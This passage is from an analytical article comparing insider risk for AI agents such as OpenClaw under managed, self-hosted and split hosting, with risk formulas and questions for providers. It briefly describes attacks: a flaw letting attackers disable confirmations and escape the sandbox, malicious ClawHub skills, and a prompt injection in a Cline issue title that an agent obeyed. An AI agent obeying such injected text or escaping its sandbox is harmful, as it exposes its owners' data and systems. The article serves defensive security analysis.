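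MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, explains how the attacker could then change the agent's settings, turn off confirmation requests, escape the sandbox and run commands directly on the computer. One click therefore gave a stranger roughly the same access as a dishonest administrator. OpenClaw's developers had released a fix, version 2026.1.29, shortly before the flaw became public on February 3. A host with a control plane like KiloClaw's could have sent the fix to every customer, but self-hosting owners had to hear about it and install it themselves.

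#### Add-ons and updates

Fortune (2026) reported that attackers had uploaded 14 fake skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons, within days. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. ClawHub now scans new skills for suspicious code, has a language model review them, and requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old. According to OpenClaw's threat model, code disguised in new ways can still get past the scanner, and an installed skill can use all the agent's privileges. Someone who publishes a harmful skill could therefore read the accountancy firm's mail and take its bank token, much as the administrator could.

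Updates carry a similar risk. Krebs on Security describes an attack in early 2026 on the programming assistant Cline, whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports. An attacker hid instructions in the title of a report, and the agent followed them. After exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. OpenClaw's threat model still lists signed updates and encryption of stored tokens as recommendations.

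Some of these risks also exist with managed services, where a customer can install a harmful skill or the host can distribute a poisoned update. Self-hosting mainly adds responsibility for configuring the network and applying fixes promptly. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) found signs that this work is hard. Of the 521 weaknesses it classified from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw, 35.3% involved access control, the largest category. People who post about problems aren't typical of all users, so the study doesn't show how many installations have them. But self-hosting customers can't leave it to anyone else to decide who may connect to an agent and what it may do for them.

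### Split deployments

Some vendors offer a split deployment, which falls between managed and self-hosted service. The customer owns the machine that runs the agent, and the vendor owns the control plane. The customer's files and credentials can stay on that machine, while the vendor provides the management web page, the task schedule and the updates.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and build software, works this way when customers use self-hosted runners. The customer installs a small program, the runner, on its own machine. The runner connects to GitHub over the internet and waits for jobs. When GitHub sends one, the runner carries out its commands and returns a log of the results. Most jobs are fixed scripts that build or test software, but a job can also start an AI agent.

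Because the runner makes the connection, the customer doesn't have to open its machine to incoming traffic, and so avoids the kind of exposure that SecurityScorecard counted. GitHub's staff also have no hypervisor under the machine and no copy of its disk. But an employee with enough control over GitHub's systems, acting alone or with colleagues, could in principle still do the following:

- Send the machine a job, which would run with all the rights the customer gave the runner.
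- Release a harmful version of the runner, which installs updates automatically unless the customer turns this off.
- Read the job instructions and returned logs, along with any passwords the customer has stored with GitHub for use in jobs.
- Change the settings that determine which of the customer's users may start a job.
- Stop sending jobs, so that the work comes to a halt.

GitHub's internal controls presumably make it hard for one person to take these actions, but the customer has to take those controls on trust, as it would a hosting company's.

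The most serious possibility is that the vendor sends the machine a job. If the accountancy firm ran its agent under a similar arrangement, the vendor could use a single command to copy the agent's transcripts and bank token to an outside server. Keeping the disk in the firm's office would do little to prevent this.

The firm would still have one advantage over customers of a fully managed service, because a vendor's employee in a split deployment has to act through the firm's own machine, and the firm can record that activity in a log the vendor doesn't control. In a fully managed service, the host's engineer can copy a virtual machine's disk without the customer seeing anything. The firm can also run the connecting program under an account that has no access to the agent's credentials. It can have the machine accept only a short list of commands, provided the vendor can't change that list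 or update the program that enforces it.

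## Comparing the insider threat in managed and self-hosted deployments

Every machine that runs an agent needs an administrator, who works for either a hosting company or the customer. Advocates of self-hosting point out that it involves few people, while advocates of managed hosting cite the controls a large company can place on its staff. Which is safer depends on a few numbers, some of which a customer can request from a provider.

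### The argument for self-hosting

1. To misuse an agent, an insider needs access to its machine or to the data it sends out.
2. The fewer people who have that access, the smaller the chance that one of them misuses it.
3. Fewer people have access when the customer runs the agent than when a hosting company does.
4. The customer chooses these people and can dismiss them.
5. An agent that the customer runs itself is therefore safer from insiders.

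ClawMate's *5 Reasons to Self-Host Your AI Assistant in 2026* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that conversations on a managed service pass through the hosting platform, the AI provider and possibly analytics companies. ClawMate is a vendor with a commercial interest in the question.

In *Debate*, Schneier (2015) said he kept his email on his own computer because he wanted control of his data, thought he could protect it better than a cloud company could, and didn't trust large corporations with it. But he expected most companies to get better security from a cloud provider than from their own staff, and his own company used cloud services.

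Self-hosting often does not reduce the number of people with access. If the accountancy firm rents a server and uses an outside model, some employees of the cloud company and the model service may have access too. The firm could avoid this by buying its own hardware and running a local model, but that is expensive.

Counting the people with access is also misleading because a provider's employee who misuses that access may harm only a few of the provider's thousands of customers, while an in-house administrator who does so always harms the same employer. This difference helps a customer only if the provider's employee can't reach every customer at once and isn't looking for that customer in particular.

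Small firms have little choice of administrator. The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that organisations with fewer than 50 employees typically have no IT or security professional on staff. The accountancy firm would have to choose between a bookkeeper and a contractor. Still, a partner who sees the bookkeeper every day might notice a grievance, and the partner could replace the contractor.

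### The argument for a provider

1. Any administrator might misuse access, whether they work for a provider or for the customer.
2. Separating duties, monitoring staff and removing logins all make misuse harder.
3. These measures require specialists and engineering work. A large provider can spread the cost over thousands of customers, but a small firm can't afford it.
4. A good provider has put these measures in place.
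5. An agent run by a good provider is therefore safer from insiders than one run by a small firm.

Several British government bodies have defended this view as buyers of cloud services. The Government Technology blog's *Why we use the cloud* (2016) praised providers for keeping software developers away from managing hardware and data centres. Defence Digital's *More secure in the public cloud* (2020) argued that the cloud makes it easy to record administrators' access across a large organisation. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Security benefits of a good cloud service* says that automated administration leaves a detailed record that deters malicious insiders, and that even administrators should have only the permissions they need.

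Much of this concerns the customer's own administrators, so a firm that self-hosts on a rented cloud machine can get some of the same benefits. The NCSC also says that neither the customer nor the insider can alter the record, but that depends on how the customer sets up its account. Nickolas Sharp, the Ubiquiti developer, had enough access to his employer's AWS account to cut the retention period for some logs to one day.

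*Cloud Computing*, a 2009 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rated the likelihood of a malicious insider at a cloud provider as medium, and lower than in traditional IT. The rating is a judgement and is not based on a count of cases.

Sellers of managed hosting make the argument too. Chawla's *Best Openclaw Alternatives For Secure, Fully Managed Agents (2026 Buyer's Guide)*, published on Kilo's website, recommends KiloClaw and advises most businesses against running OpenClaw on an unmanaged server. Hostinger, which sells both kinds of hosting, says the managed kind can be safer for beginners. Their reasons mostly concern weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, such as exposed ports and missing updates.

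Ampere.sh's *OpenClaw security vs cloud security* calls services such as ChatGPT "trust-the-provider" and OpenClaw "trust-yourself". It also applies "trust-yourself" to managed OpenClaw, which is misleading because customers of Ampere.sh's managed hosting have to trust Ampere.sh.

The weakest step is assuming that the provider is good. Schneier thought that some cloud companies put great effort into security and many did not, and that customers couldn't tell them apart. Chawla compares six managed OpenClaw hosts and credits only KiloClaw with a published independent assessment, which mainly tested the separation between customers. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one GPU cloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Another provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or reword a finding because it could damage the brand.

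Small firms do have some controls. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 73% of British businesses said they restricted administrator rights, but only 30% said they monitored their users. Restricting rights keeps other employees out of the machine that runs the agent, but it does little about the administrator, who has to keep those rights and whom most firms don't monitor.

### A simple formula

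The two arguments disagree about quantities that a customer can multiply together:

yearly chance of harm = people with access × chance that one misuses it × share of customers one misuse touches × chance that controls fail

Suppose a hosting company has 5,000 customers and 50 employees who can access the customers' agents, while a self-hosting customer has two administrators. Each of these employees and administrators has a 1 in 2,000 chance of misusing their access each year. For simplicity, controls always fail on both sides, so the last term is 1. These inputs are invented because breach statistics don't show how often a person with access misuses it.

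| Deployment | Calculation | Yearly chance of harm to one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Managed, one misuse touches 10 customers | 50 × 1/2,000 × 10/5,000 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |
| Self-hosted | 2 × 1/2,000 × 1 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |
| Managed, one misuse touches every customer | 50 × 1/2,000 × 1 | 0.025 (1 in 40) |

The managed agent's risk is one-twentieth of the self-hosted agent's in the first row and 25 times as high in the last, although the same number of people have access in both rows. The risks are equal when the share of customers is 4%, or 200 customers, because 50 times 4% is two.

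The break-even share doesn't depend on how honest insiders are, as long as they are equally honest at the host and the customer. Better controls can change it, though. For example, if the host's controls stop half of all attempts and the customer's stop none, the share doubles to 8%, or 400 customers.

### Changing the inputs

#### A customer who is a likely target

The calculation assumes that dishonest employees pick customers at random, but the people who recruited Twitter's employees wanted information about particular users. Suppose one in five misuses at the host targets a prominent politician's agent. The politician's yearly risk is then 50 × 1/2,000 × 1/5 = 0.005, or five times the self-hosted figure.

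An attacker targeting the politician could also bribe the politician's own administrators, so the risk of self-hosting would rise too. Schneier expected ordinary criminals to prefer small, poorly defended networks, and intelligence agencies to prefer a provider that holds many organisations' data. But criminals also target providers' staff. ENISA warned in 2009 that gangs would increasingly target cloud employees, as they already had bank call-centre workers, and the bribery of Coinbase's support agents followed that pattern.

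#### Removed logins

Some of a host's employees can usually reach every customer by releasing software. Suppose that five of the 50 employees control releases and the other 45 are support staff with logins. If each of the five has a 1/2,000 chance of attempting a harmful release, and a second reviewer stops nine in ten of those releases, the release staff add 5 × 1/2,000 × 1/10, or 0.00025, to each customer's risk.

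If each misuse by support staff touches ten customers, support staff add only 0.000045 to the total. Removing their logins cuts the total by about 15%, and the host would gain more from stricter reviews of its releases. If a single support key opens every machine, support staff add 0.0225, and removing their logins cuts the total by 99%.

#### Attested machines

Remote attestation lowers the chance that an insider's attempt succeeds. Suppose that attestation, together with a disk key that the customer releases only after checking the machine, defeats 19 of every 20 attempts. The politician's risk would then fall from 0.005 to 0.00025, a quarter of the original self-hosted figure. The improvement would be much smaller if nobody outside the host had inspected the measured code.

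#### Risks that add up

A self-hosting customer who uses an outside model also faces a risk from the model service's staff. If the service has a million customers and 200 employees who can read prompts, and each misuse affects 1,000 customers, this adds 0.0001 a year to that customer's risk.

Managed hosting doesn't remove the customer's own insiders either. Someone at the accountancy firm has to hold the account with the host, and that person may be able to read the agent's conversations and change its instructions. If one employee holds the account, the comparison becomes much closer:

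| Whose staff | Managed | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company (10 customers per misuse) | 0.00005 | None |
| Customer | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Model service | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.00065 | 0.0011 |

The managed agent is now less than twice as safe as the self-hosted one, compared with 20 times as safe in the first calculation. Running either deployment on a cloud company's servers would add a further risk. Adding the risks together is accurate enough while they are this small, but the harms differ because the model service doesn't normally receive the bank token.

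### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives one customer's risk, so it doesn't show how many customers are harmed together. At the break-even point, 5,000 self-hosting customers would suffer five misuses a year on average. If they all used the same host, they would suffer one misuse every 40 years on average, but it would harm 200 customers at once. The long-run number of victims is the same. ENISA similarly rates the impact of a provider insider as the same as in traditional IT for a single customer, but higher in aggregate.

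Losses on that scale matter to regulators and insurers. ENISA's *The double-edged sword of Cloud computing in Critical Information Infrastructure Protection* warns that the concentration of users and data lets a single attack on a software flaw affect millions of people. Such losses can also matter to an individual firm, because its payroll supplier might be harmed on the same day and the host might not be able to afford to compensate everyone.

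How long misuse lasts depends on when someone detects it. A provider's employee who opens ten customers' files leaves ten sets of traces, which is more evidence to detect than the single set an in-house administrator leaves. However, the provider's customers usually learn of the misuse only if the provider tells them, whereas a self-hosting firm knows as soon as it detects the misuse itself.

The potential harm also varies. An in-house administrator knows which files would hurt the firm most, but any insider can do less harm through an agent with few permissions. Civic (2026), which sells permission controls for agents, argues that no hosting provider governs what an agent does once it is running. Its own service checks each request before passing it to a tool, and can limit the agent to reading mail, for example. This would restrict an insider who controls the agent's machine, unless an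 unrestricted mail login is stored there. But Civic logs every tool call, so its customers must also trust Civic's staff.

Recourse also differs between the two deployments. A self-hosting firm can dismiss its own administrator and sue, though the administrator may have little money. A hosting company probably has more, but its contract may limit what it pays. Schneier suggested asking Amazon Web Services or Salesforce to cover a customer's losses from a breach, to find out how little customers could demand. He also pointed out that a company with its own data centre at least sees a copy of any court order for its data.

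### Three customers

#### A lone user

A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is its only administrator, so the in-house risk is zero. Under the first set of inputs, managed hosting would add a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 from the host's staff. Self-hosting is safer overall only if it raises the yearly risk from outsiders by less than that. The tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet suggest that many owners wouldn't keep the increase that small.

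Ampere.sh's *Managed vs Self-Hosted OpenClaw* estimates that self-hosting takes three to eight hours to set up and two to four hours a month after that. Ampere.sh sells managed hosting, so it has a reason to estimate high. A hobbyist who enjoys the work and keeps up with updates can reasonably self-host, as even Chawla concedes. Others would probably be safer with a managed service.

A journalist with confidential sources is a more likely target and has more reason to prevent a host's staff from accessing the agent. The journalist could do this by self-hosting with a local model, preferably with help from someone who can secure the machine.

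#### The accountancy firm

The accountancy firm's totals were 0.00065 for managed hosting and 0.0011 for self-hosting. Adding the five employees who control the host's releases raises the managed figure to about 0.0009. The inputs are too uncertain for the remaining difference to be meaningful, so the firm shouldn't choose on insider risk alone. A managed service has the advantage in keeping outsiders out, because the firm has no one who can do that work well.

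This holds only if the host keeps each employee's reach well below the break-even share. The firm should also give the account to a partner instead of the bookkeeper, since a partner has more to lose from harming the firm's clients. If no affordable host will explain what its staff can reach, the firm might do better to have its IT contractor run the agent and a partner keep the logs. It could also wait, or limit what the agent can access.

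#### A bank

A bank with its own data centre might have 40 administrators who can reach the agent, compared with 50 at a provider. If controls are equal, the break-even share is 40/50, or 80% of the provider's customers, so self-hosting would be safer only if nearly every misuse at the provider affected the bank. If the bank limits access to a team of four, the break-even share falls to 8%. Self-hosting would then be safer, because a bank is a likely enough target that more than 8% of misuses at the provider would affect it.

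The bank can also inspect its own controls instead of relying on someone else's description of them, and it sees any court order. Self-hosting with a small, closely watched team is therefore the better choice for its most sensitive agents. For the rest, it could rent attested machines and hold the keys itself. Unlike the accountancy firm, it has the staff to check the attestation and the bargaining power to demand access records.

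### Questions for a provider

*Cloud Security Guide for SMEs* (Dekker and Liveri, 2015) lists 12 security questions for small firms to ask a cloud provider, with examples of supporting evidence. It acknowledges that small firms usually can't negotiate contracts and that a provider may not answer every customer's questionnaire, so a firm may have to look for answers on the provider's website and in its certificates. For questions about staff and access control, the guide accepts a provider's self-assessment as evidence. That evidence is too weak for a customer worried about the provider's own staff.

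The questions below are specific to insiders and agents. The first three help a customer estimate the inputs to the formula.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many employees can reach my agent machine, including its backups? | A list of roles with the number of people in each, checked by an auditor |
| How many customers can one employee reach without anyone else's help? | The access rules, and a test using an ordinary support account |
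| What would an engineer have to do to open a shell on my machine? | An outside review of the design, plus a test by someone with an administrator's account |
| Who can send new code or settings to my machine, and who must approve them? | Release records showing a second person's approval, or a public log of releases |
| Which other companies can reach the machine or receive my prompts? | A current list of suppliers, with their retention terms |
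| Will you tell me each time an employee opens my data? | A sample access record and a promise in the contract |
| Can the people named in your access logs change them? | Proof that another team keeps the logs, or a signed log that I can check |
| How do you screen staff, and how soon do you close their accounts when they leave? | An auditor's comparison of leaving dates with account closures |
| How often did you use emergency access last year? | A yearly count with reasons |
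| Can I check which code is running before I release my key? | Attestation that my own computer verifies, and an outside review of the code |
| What will you pay if an employee misuses my data? | The liability clause and its cap |

Staff screening is a worthwhile control. The British government's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* warns that without it, staff are more likely to compromise customers' data. But a background check covers only a person's past, so it can't show who will later accept a bribe.

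A provider may answer any of these questions with anything from a sentence on its website to a test result. *Implementing the Cloud Security Principles* (2014), from CESG, then the British government's security advisers, explains the weakness of each kind of evidence. If a provider only describes its controls, the customer depends on its honesty. A contract helps if its terms are specific and measurable, but a court may not enforce vague ones. A certificate may cover the wrong part of the service, and under some standards the auditor checks only that a control exists. Testing shows whether the controls work, but only on the day of the test. A design review can miss a badly configured server.

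CESG notes that combining several kinds gives greater assurance. For staff access, a design review and a test make a good pair.

Few small hosts will have evidence for every row. If the accountancy firm can get only one answer, it should ask how many customers a single employee can reach alone. A host that gives each engineer access to one machine per support ticket can answer immediately and show the rule that enforces this limit. If one employee can reach every customer, the firm should assume it is on the wrong side of the break-even point.
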